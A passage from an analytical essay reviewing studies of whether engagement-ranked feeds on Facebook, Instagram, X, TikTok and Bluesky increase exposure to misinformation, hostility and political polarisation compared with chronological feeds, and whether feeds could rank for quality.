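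Platforms also make editorial judgements when they penalise low-quality posts. Upworthy was a site famous for its clickbait headlines. Stein, a former employee, says in *No, Facebook does not just “show people what they want”* that readers clicked on its stories, spent a long time on them, shared them and came back for more. But Mark Zuckerberg and Chris Cox, then a vice president of product, had read criticism of clickbait and decided that users needed better news. On 19 December 2013 Facebook changed its feed, and Upworthy's traffic fell by half overnight.

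Stein naturally thinks well of Upworthy's stories, but also admits that less scrupulous sites had copied its style. Facebook's later tests give its executives some support, since users whose feeds had fewer penalties for things like clickbait eventually became less active. But Zuckerberg and Cox didn't have those results in 2013. They were acting on their own view of what people should read, as a newspaper editor does. Their decision, though, affected every publisher that relied on Facebook for readers, not just one newspaper.

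## Do ranked feeds show more falsehood than chronological ones?

The evidence that false or hostile posts attract more engagement is much stronger than the evidence that ranked feeds show people more of them. Critics of ranked feeds often infer the second claim from the first, but it needs separate evidence, because platforms also adjust their rankings for quality and a newest-first feed lets bad posts in too.

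### What people pass on

The best-known study of the first claim is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. They followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some three million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. People were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

Twitter showed tweets newest first for most of those years, so this is mainly evidence about what people share without engagement-based ranking. The sample also contains only stories that somebody thought worth checking, so it would seldom include a true report about roadworks or a dull falsehood.

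Newer data are more mixed. In the 2024 election tweets that Li and Gao studied, links to unreliable sources drew less engagement in total than links to mainstream news. But Li and Gao also cite a 2021 study by Edelson and colleagues, which found that misinformation sources on Facebook got disproportionate engagement per follower. In *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback uses the term "misinformation premium" for the extra interactions that low-credibility accounts attract.

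These findings are compatible. Suppose a hoax site with 10,000 followers gets 200 interactions on a post, while a newspaper with a million followers gets 5,000. The newspaper gets far more engagement in total, but the hoax site gets four times as much per follower. The rate per follower probably matters more for ranking, because the software predicts how likely a particular viewer is to engage.

The evidence on hostility is more consistent. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel found a 12% increase in sharing for each moral-emotional word. If the effect compounds, a tweet with five such words would get about 76% more shares than the same tweet without them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden studied about 2.7 million posts by news outlets and members of Congress, and found that people shared posts about political opponents twice as often. Cunningham and colleagues report that the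 effect of words about the other side was 4.8 times as strong as that of negative words in general, and 6.7 times as strong as that of moral-emotional words.

These are correlations, and a real scandal could produce both angrier posts and more sharing. The studies also don't measure accuracy.

### Two famous lists of top posts

Cunningham writes that half of Facebook's most-seen posts about the 2016 US election were misinformation. The figure seems to come from a BuzzFeed News analysis by Craig Silverman, which compared the 20 most successful false election stories with the 20 most successful election stories from major news sites. In the last three months of the campaign, the false stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, and those from major news sites drew about 7.4 million.

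The result is striking, but the "half" reflects Silverman's decision to pick 20 of each. The comparison may also overstate how popular the hoaxes were relative to real news, because dozens of outlets report a real event and divide the readers between them, whereas a hoax about the Pope endorsing a candidate may have only one main version.

In 2021 Facebook began publishing lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, checked these lists each quarter through 2021 and 2022. Between 60 and 80% of the posts failed at least one basic test, because the account was anonymous, the content was copied, a spammy network of pages or groups had spread it, or it broke Facebook's rules. An accurate recipe copied by an anonymous page would also fail, so the result describes where posts came from rather than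 whether they were true. There is also no matching figure for ordinary posts. But the result shows that Facebook's quality scores failed to keep a lot of junk out of the most-viewed posts.

### Turning off the ranking in 2020

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest public test of the second claim. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers randomly assigned consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram, more than 20,000 on each platform, to keep their ranked feed or get a newest-first one. Meta employees worked on the study, but the academics had the final say over what it reported.

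The table uses figures from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The last column is the share in the ranked feed adjusted by the reported change.

| Type of post | Share of ranked feed | Change in chronological feed | Implied share of chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
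| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

On Facebook, the chronological feed showed more posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed but fewer uncivil posts. On Instagram, it showed slightly more posts from untrustworthy sources and no fewer uncivil ones. The ranked feed was therefore worse only for incivility on Facebook, whereas some critics expect ranking to increase both falsehood and hostility. One possible explanation for the additional untrustworthy posts is that untrustworthy pages may post a lot, which makes them more visible in a newest-first feed.

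People with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to that time, by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, they still saw about 35% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 10% more on Instagram.

These averages probably don't describe many users. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) examined data on all active American adults on the two platforms. They found that the average user saw relatively little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small group saw most of it. For many people, changing the order of the feed may have made almost no difference to how much they saw from these sources.

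### Why the result doesn't clear engagement ranking

The ranked feed in the experiment also used quality scores, which could have hidden the effect of ranking by engagement. Suppose 3% of the available posts come from untrustworthy sources, and ranking by engagement alone would raise that to 6% of the feed. If quality scores then remove two thirds of those posts, the user sees about 2%. The ranked feed would show a smaller share of untrustworthy posts than the chronological one, even though ranking by engagement alone would have doubled that share.

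The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which engagement ranking was harmless, but it shows that simply switching to a newest-first feed, as some critics recommend, can increase people's exposure to untrustworthy sources.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds instead of changing the whole ranking. The amount of content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, which supports what Facebook's staff had reported about reshares. But political news fell by more than half, and Guess points out that trustworthy sources were more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares to make a feed more accurate therefore also removes content from trustworthy sources.

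In another experiment, described by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, the researchers reduced what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. That is a larger reduction than any from using the ranked feed instead of the chronological one. How much of this material people see evidently depends a great deal on which sources the platform holds back.

### The emergency measures

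Facebook changed its ranked feed while the experiment was running. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency changes, which staff called "break-glass" measures, intended to slow viral posts and reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that these measures made the ranked feed look unusually good, and that Guess and colleagues should have reported them.

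Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that recorded how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021 than in the months before and after. They found a similar result using another company's ratings of the outlets.

The measures seem to explain only part of the experiment's result. As a rough correction, if the ranked feed's 2.6% was 24% lower than normal, its normal share would have been about 3.4%, and the chronological feed's 4.4% would still be 28% higher. If the measures began on 3 November, they covered only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the chronological feed's share would be about 46% higher than the ranked feed's normal share.

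This correction assumes that the measures didn't affect the chronological feed. It also combines two definitions of "untrustworthy". Guess and colleagues counted every post by an account with two or more reports against it, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting. The public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. False election claims may also have surged after the vote, in which case the 24% understates the measures' effect.

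Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had said publicly it was changing the algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed the change widely. I think the critics are right that the paper should have described the measures, because a reader who sees "the Facebook algorithm" in a study will assume it means the usual one.

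Facebook's usual algorithm has also changed since then. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked 40 news organisations and found that reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, and they also gained the most when Facebook reversed its policy in 2025 and reactions to news recovered. Reactions are only a rough guide to what people saw, but the pattern suggests a repeat of the 2020 experiment could now produce different results.

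### Twitter's chronological group

Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, which allows a longer comparison, although it concerns abuse more than falsehood. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich, which found that these users had about an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts than people with the ranked feed. The ranked feed also included quality scores, so the same objection applies.

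If the 8% refers to the share of posts that were abusive, these users still saw roughly a third fewer abusive posts, because they saw 38% fewer posts of any kind. A user who wants to avoid abuse might reasonably prefer the chronological feed, even though a larger share of it is abusive. But on Facebook, the chronological feed probably increased both the number and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

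Huszár and colleagues also used Twitter's randomised groups, in a study of about 2 million users. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the study found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Among American news outlets, ranking favoured the more partisan ones over those in the centre, but this doesn't show whether it favoured less accurate ones.

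### Audits of X since the takeover

More recent audits of X find that its ranked feed is more hostile, but they don't clearly show that it is less reliable. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 invented Americans and choosing which posts to like and whom to follow.

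Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological Following feed and were 39% more common in the ranked For You feed. Polarising posts, which set social or political groups against each other, rose from 14% to about 18.5%. The increase in toxic posts appeared only in the feeds of left-leaning accounts, which saw 80% more of them in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no clear difference. Epstein and colleagues similarly found that X's ranking suited Democrats' values less well.

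The researchers didn't check whether the posts were true. Only For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so some of its extra toxicity may come from whom X recommends and not from how it orders their posts. X may also show different posts to new accounts run by a language model than to people who have used X for years.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined reliability with 243 American users. In late 2023, they installed a browser extension that gave them only the ranked feed for one week and only the chronological feed for another, in random order. News links appeared in 0.94% of tweets in the ranked week and 3.26% in the chronological week. The sources in the ranked week were also less extreme, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

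The difference in reliability between the two feeds' news links wasn't statistically significant, although the paper's summary calls the ranked feed's news "slightly more reliable". Even if the links were equally reliable, the ranked week would have had less than a third as many links to unreliable sites per thousand tweets, because it had fewer news links. But the method can't detect falsehoods written in the tweets themselves, and X's ranking may have replaced some news articles with tweets of that kind. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier audits with artificial accounts, in which Twitter's ranking slightly favoured low-quality news sources.

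### When equal engagement brings more views

*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) seems to show directly that Twitter promoted unreliable sources just before this period. Corsi collected about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. He grouped the tweets that linked to rated sites by similar engagement and follower counts, then compared views within each group. Tweets linking to low-credibility sites got 19% more views on COVID-19 and 96% more on climate change.

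Corsi's result is that low-credibility tweets got more views than other tweets with the same engagement, so each viewer was less likely to engage with them. For example, if two tweets each have 100 likes, but one has 10,000 views and the other has 12,000, each viewer of the second was less likely to like it. The result could mean that Twitter showed low-credibility tweets more than their engagement warranted, or that viewers ignored them more often. Neither explanation matches the usual criticism of engagement ranking, which is that falsehoods rise because people engage with them more.

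Most of the difference also came from tweets in the top quarter for both engagement and followers. That group can include accounts of very different sizes, so its tweets may not have been closely matched. Li and Gao found the opposite when they compared views without matching the tweets in this way.

### TikTok, YouTube and the rest

Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) measured how much misinformation people see on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers judged 500 posts per platform in each country. The posts were about subjects of public interest, and popular ones were more likely to be sampled. By October 2025, misinformation's share on TikTok had risen to about 25%, according to Science Feedback.

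| Platform | Misinformation in the first measurement |
|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% |
| Facebook | about 13% |
| X | about 11% |
| YouTube | about 8% |
| Instagram | about 8% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% |

The sample mostly excluded posts such as dance videos and holiday photos, so these figures are not shares of everything people watch. Only LinkedIn supplied the random sample the researchers requested, so the figures for the other platforms depend more on how the researchers found posts.

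The fact-checkers judged individual posts rather than relying on a list of bad websites, which is an advantage over most of the audits of X. But they didn't compare the results with a chronological feed, so the measurement can't show how much ranking added to the misinformation. TikTok and LinkedIn both rank by engagement, yet TikTok's figure was about ten times as high. The people who post, the subjects they discuss and each platform's quality rules must account for much of the difference.

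*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 323 week-long runs with artificial accounts. Accounts that had first watched Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that had first watched Democratic ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares and comments, so popularity alone doesn't seem to explain it. Like the Twitter result, though, this finding is about party slant rather than falsehood.

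### The comparison that would isolate engagement

A clean test would need four feeds instead of two. The percentages in this table are invented, and continue the earlier example:

| Share of feed from untrustworthy sources | Without quality scores | With quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 3% | 1% |
| Ranked by predicted engagement | 6% | 2% |

Most studies compare a ranked feed with all its filters (the bottom right cell) to a chronological feed that keeps only some of them (somewhere in the top row). If the chronological feed keeps very few, ranking seems to reduce the share of falsehood, with 2% against 3%. But when both feeds have the same filters, as they do within each column, engagement ranking doubles the share.

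To make that comparison, a platform would randomly assign users to two feeds that differ only in whether they use predicted engagement. Both would draw on the same posts and use the same quality scores and rules about variety. Fact-checkers would judge a sample of posts from each feed without knowing which feed they came from, and would check the claims instead of the source's reputation.

Facebook ran half of such a test in its long experiment with fewer quality scores, which compared the two cells in the bottom row. The published accounts cover only how active people were, not how many false posts they saw. Li and Gao's simulation changes only the scoring formula, but every formula they tried rewards engagement in some way, so the simulation can't show what would happen without that reward.

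Outsiders may soon be able to do part of this. X says people can run the ranker it released in August 2026, so researchers could score the same posts with and without the engagement predictions. They would still need real users' histories and a fair sample of the posts X considered but didn't show.

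## Do ranked feeds change opinions or deepen polarisation?

The former Facebook researcher who spoke to Hao said that models built to maximise engagement made users "measurably" more polarised. Testing that claim requires measuring people's attitudes as well as the contents of their feeds. Academics have now run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and Bluesky. They found that changing a feed can shift some opinions and feelings, usually slightly, but that switching the ranking off has very little effect on them.

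### Three months without ranking

In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues also surveyed the users whose feeds they had changed. People with a chronological feed did not differ significantly from people with the usual ranked feed in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

"No significant difference" can mean that there was no effect or that the effect was too small to detect. Cunningham writes in a post about the experiments that the estimated effects on affective polarisation were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as an average year's growth.

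The feeds stayed changed for three months, but the researchers asked people about their feelings after about six weeks on average, so the test of attitudes was also shorter than it is usually said to be.

The companion experiment that removed reshares from Facebook feeds also had no detectable effect on polarisation, but it lowered users' knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations. Although these users saw much less from untrustworthy sources, they got no better at telling true claims from false ones.

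### Switching X's ranking on

Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had been using a ranked feed for years. If the ranking had already changed their opinions, a few weeks without it might not change them back. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this by switching the ranking on for some people and off for others.

The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company. X had no part in the study. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked For You feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological Following feed. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned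 feed most or all of the time.

Around 1,200 of these people started on the chronological feed, and about half of them switched to the ranked one. The first three columns of figures compare the people who switched with those who stayed. The last column gives the effect of the opposite switch on the roughly 3,760 people who started on the ranked feed.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
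|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the ranking on moved people to the right on all three political questions. Inflation, immigration and crime were among the issues classed as Republican priorities. Switching the ranking off had no effects statistically distinguishable from zero. The group that switched it off was about three times as large, so a reversal of the same size would probably have shown up.

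Both estimates are uncertain, since the 4.7 points could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 and the 5.5 points anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, it moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The combined result also makes it less likely that the researchers found an effect just because they asked many questions.

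People took more conservative positions on the topics of the day, but they didn't become more Republican or dislike the other party more. The study's combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) moved by −0.004 standard deviations when the ranking was switched on and 0.002 when it was switched off. Most of the shift in positions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

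None of these questions tests factual beliefs. Someone who starts to rank immigration above health care has changed her priorities, but she hasn't necessarily been misled.

### Why the effect may last

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts by news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%, and entertainment accounts' share from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

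This swap matters for accuracy because news organisations employ people to check stories and activists generally don't, though the researchers didn't check whether the posts were true. The ranking also favoured popular posts, as expected. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people follow some of the accounts the ranked feed shows them. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. For example, a woman whose chronological feed has 100 posts a day might try the ranked feed for seven weeks and follow two activists who each post ten times a day. When she went back to the chronological feed, 20 of its 120 daily posts would come from accounts she found through the ranked feed.

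The researchers estimated this from the chronological feeds available to people at the end of the study. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, and 28% more by conservative activists, than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Only 599 people ran the extension at that point, and most of them had started on the ranked feed, so these figures are rough.

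The same mechanism could explain why switching off the ranked feed for seven weeks didn't measurably move people's opinions back, even though they saw many more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. People who had used the ranked feed for years had already followed the accounts they liked, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts.

The two groups may also have responded differently because they contained different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a college education. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but someone who goes into the settings to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways that a survey doesn't capture. Many of these users had probably seen the ranked feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment may not show how a person's first weeks with it affect them. The researchers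 also didn't turn the ranked feed on and then off again for the same users, which would have tested the mechanism more directly.

It isn't clear why the ranking favoured conservative posts. According to the paper, its results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues instead that the system promotes whatever is engaging, which in that time and place happened to be conservative. His explanation has some support, because Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured the right before Musk bought the company. If Quattrociocchi is correct, a similar ranker could move people to the left in another country.

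### Moving only the hostile posts

Another experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 American users run a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. As the For You feed loaded, the extension sent political posts to a language model, which flagged those that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension then moved only the flagged posts, down for some users and up for others.

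People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compare the shift to about three years of change in the United States. By Cunningham's figure for the national trend, three years of change is about 0.08 standard deviations.

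This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, rather than only attracting people who already were. Participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction, so they couldn't easily give the answers the researchers hoped for. The ten-day experiment was too short to show whether the feelings last. Participants with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, so a company that copied the change might lose some engagement.

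The experiment didn't compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, so it can't show by itself that X's ranking polarises people. For that to follow, the ranking must also show people more hostile posts, and the audits by Milli and Morosini suggest that it does. But switching the ranking on in 2023 didn't change affective polarisation, and an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would probably have been detectable.

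One possible explanation is that switching to the ranked feed changes many things at once. It brings in more activists, but also more entertainment, and it removes a lot of news. If a singer's holiday photos replace a report on a political scandal, the user may end up no angrier overall, even if some of the other new posts are more hostile. The browser extension changed little besides the hostile posts. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits both results.

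### What people think the other side feels

Ranking may also change what people believe about each other. William Brady, who co-wrote the meta-analysis on moral-emotional words, and his colleagues studied this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026), they randomly assigned about 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users.

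Participants had to log in twice a day and fill in a survey every Sunday. The survey asked them to estimate what percentage of Bluesky posts were toxic political content, how acceptable other users found such posts, and how much supporters of each party disliked supporters of the other. *Nature*'s referees reviewed the plan before the experiment began, so the researchers had less freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

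Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, reports that the engagement feed amplified toxic political posts and posts that were emotional, moralising or about one group against another. The researchers conclude that this distorted users' sense of what was normal on Bluesky and made the two parties seem to dislike each other more.

A feed can mislead people in this way even if every post in it is true. Suppose 5% of the posts on Bluesky are toxic but 15% of those in a woman's feed are. If she takes her feed as a fair sample, she will think toxic posts are three times as common on the site as they are. She might then conclude that most people accept such posts, or that her opponents hate her more than they do. Fact-checkers could not correct this by labelling posts, because the error comes from how the posts were selected.

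The experiment provides weaker evidence about people's own hostility, because its main outcomes were beliefs about others and the researchers treated each participant's own dislike of the other party as an exploratory measure. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) likens it to the feeds most platforms use, but no company has spent years tuning it. Participants also had to log in twice a day, so they may have seen more of the feed than they would have chosen to.

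### After Facebook's 2018 change

These experiments changed the feeds of volunteers, while the feeds of nearly everyone they knew stayed the same. In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking for all its users when it switched to MSI. Germano and colleagues looked for the effects in opinion polls, using a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among people exposed to Facebook − change among a comparison group

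If both groups became more extreme by the same amount, because of the news for instance, the estimate would be zero.

Their Italian data come from interviews by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. Ipsos didn't ask about Facebook, so the researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, reasoning that almost 80% of Italian internet users were on Facebook. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more in the internet group than in the comparison group, across a sample of 26,558 people.

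Affective polarisation, measured on a smaller sample of 14,837, also rose more in the internet group. The paper's text gives the increase as around 0.9 of a standard deviation, which would be very large. But its table shows an increase of 0.067 on a measure whose standard deviation is 0.57. That is about 0.12 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from roughly 0.01 to 0.22.

The American data come from six Pew surveys between 2016 and 2019, with 11,234 responses. Pew asked which platforms people used, so the researchers could compare Facebook users with users of other social media. The share calling themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative" started at 19% and rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users, depending on the statistical controls. These surveys lacked questions that measure affective polarisation, so the evidence that MSI increased it comes only from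 Italy.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Facebook had not updated its ranking. In Italy, they had moved in parallel before 2018. But Italy held a general election on 4 March, and the gap in extremism became statistically clear only from the third month after the update. People who followed politics online may have reacted differently to the election. Leaving out the interviews from January to March made the estimates larger, which suggests that the campaign wasn't responsible. The remaining interviews, however, took place while the parties were still arguing over who would govern.

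In the United States, the change might partly reflect who stayed on Facebook, since some people left after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If 19 of every 100 users held very liberal or very conservative views and ten moderates quit, the share with those views would rise to 19 out of 90, or 21%, without anyone changing their mind. Departures on that scale would account for about two of the 4 to 7 percentage points, so they probably aren't the whole explanation.

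### Telling true from false

The evidence on false beliefs is more reassuring. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested whether Americans got worse at telling true claims from false ones when they used social media more. They surveyed one group five times around the 2020 election and another seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tracking software on people's phones and computers recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, for 624 people in the first group and 1,010 in the second.

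Before each survey, the researchers picked stories that had recently drawn high engagement and turned them into short claims, some true and some false. They scored people from 0 to 1 on how well they told the true claims from the false ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was about 0.75. Scores were not significantly linked to tracked use of any of the four platforms, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more did very slightly better, but this link did not appear in the tracking data.

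This counts against the idea that social media makes most people much worse at recognising falsehoods. The study measured time on each platform, not what the feed showed or in what order, so it doesn't test ranking. A person could learn several true things and one false one on Facebook, and her score might not change, even though a better ranking might have kept the false one out of her feed. As Li and colleagues point out, an average could also hide an effect on the small group who see most of the false information.

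Experiments that paid people to quit Facebook suggest that it had been giving them both news and errors. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people's political knowledge became less accurate after they stopped using Facebook for a month. In a 2020 experiment, people who quit knew less about current events but were better at separating true claims from false ones.

An earlier study by one of the same researchers, *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019), also found small and uneven effects. Social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, especially among strong partisans, but had no effect on beliefs about his opponent. In 2016, it had no overall effect on beliefs about the campaign issues.

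### How the results fit together

The studies that measured affective polarisation look contradictory until one compares what each of them changed:

| | What changed | When measured | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off for individual users | After about 6 weeks | No more than about 0.03, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on for individual users | After about 7 weeks | About 0 (combined with partisanship) |
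| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down for individual users | Within 10 days | About 0.08 in either direction |
| Germano and colleagues, Italy | Ranking weights changed for every user | Over about 6 months | About +0.12 |

Switching the whole ranking on or off had little effect on hostility. Targeting hostile posts had a larger effect, and so did changing the ranking for everybody, if the Italian estimate is right. The Italian study has the weakest design of the four because it did not randomly assign people to groups.

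Opinions about current events are probably easier to change than hostility towards the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the other side are too rigid to shift much in a few weeks. A man who has disliked Democrats for twenty years may have no settled view about an investigation that began last month. If he sees activists call it unfair in his feed every day, he can come to agree without disliking Democrats any more.

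The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up about half of what Gauthier's participants saw on X, compared with about 14% of the ranked feed on Facebook and 5% on Instagram in 2020. A ranking algorithm that promoted the same kinds of political posts on all three would therefore have fewer opportunities to influence people on Facebook and Instagram. Cunningham points out that Facebook had also reduced the amount of partisan material in circulation before the 2020 experiment.

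Experiments on individual users also miss any effect that ranking has on everyone at once, such as a change in what politicians post. Germano and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with the Facebook experiment, and add that attitudes may take longer than three months to change.

Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 to 20 times what the 2020 experiments would measure, based on factors such as how long people have used social media, how many of their friends use it and how much of their use an experiment changes. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and just over half of the growth in American polarisation since 1978. Allowing for the margin of error, the true individual effect could be nearly 0.06, and multiplying that by 20 would account for all of the growth. The experiments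 are equally compatible with an individual effect of zero, in which case the total effect would also be zero.

The experiments in which people quit Facebook don't settle the matter either. Researchers often cite the 2018 experiment as showing that Facebook polarises people. In that experiment, quitting reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, but Cunningham found that much of this came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. Neither of the index's two measures of affective polarisation changed significantly.

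Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarisation, mostly because of evidence from outside the experiments. American polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. He guesses that social media provides only about a quarter of people's exposure to political news, with cable television and talk radio supplying much of the partisan material. In a comparison of a dozen countries over four decades, affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others, with no clear connection to how many people were online.

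## Can a feed rank for truth as well as engagement?

Researchers made X users feel slightly warmer towards the other party by moving only hostile posts in their feeds, without help from X. Platforms can rerank their own feeds by adding terms to the ranking formula that don't depend on engagement, or by removing some that do. Most of the terms they have tried measure something that tends to accompany accuracy, because accuracy itself is slow to check.

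### Quality scores and the two-week test

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, and two cases suggest that this biases them against quality scores. Facebook ran a long test with fewer quality scores, called the "minimal integrity holdout", and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. In both cases the scores looked harmful at first but the later figures reversed, so a two-week test would probably have led to the wrong decision. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the scores against clickbait and pages full of adverts made the most difference at Facebook, and a team proposing to add them would have seen its numbers fall.

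Results can reverse like this if clickbait makes people look at more posts today but slightly less likely to return. Suppose removing the scores adds 0.4% to the posts people see per visit, about the rise Facebook saw after a month, but reduces visits by another 0.05% each month. Total views would be higher for the first eight months and lower after that, with a drop of about 0.8% after two years. The monthly figure is invented, and the published accounts don't give the size or start date of Facebook's real loss.

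A company can't run every test for two years, but it can use one long experiment to learn what to measure in short ones. If a year-long holdout showed that cutting clickbait views by 1% eventually raised daily users by 0.1%, teams could measure clickbait views for two weeks and estimate the long-term effect on daily users. Managers would still have to trust the estimate. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Tech Policy Press that it is hard to convince someone that a change that hurts today's metrics will help in two years.

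YouTube has also tried to change the metric. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time" but hadn't settled how it would work. YouTube uses such metrics to set staff pay as well as to design its recommender, so a better one could affect many decisions.

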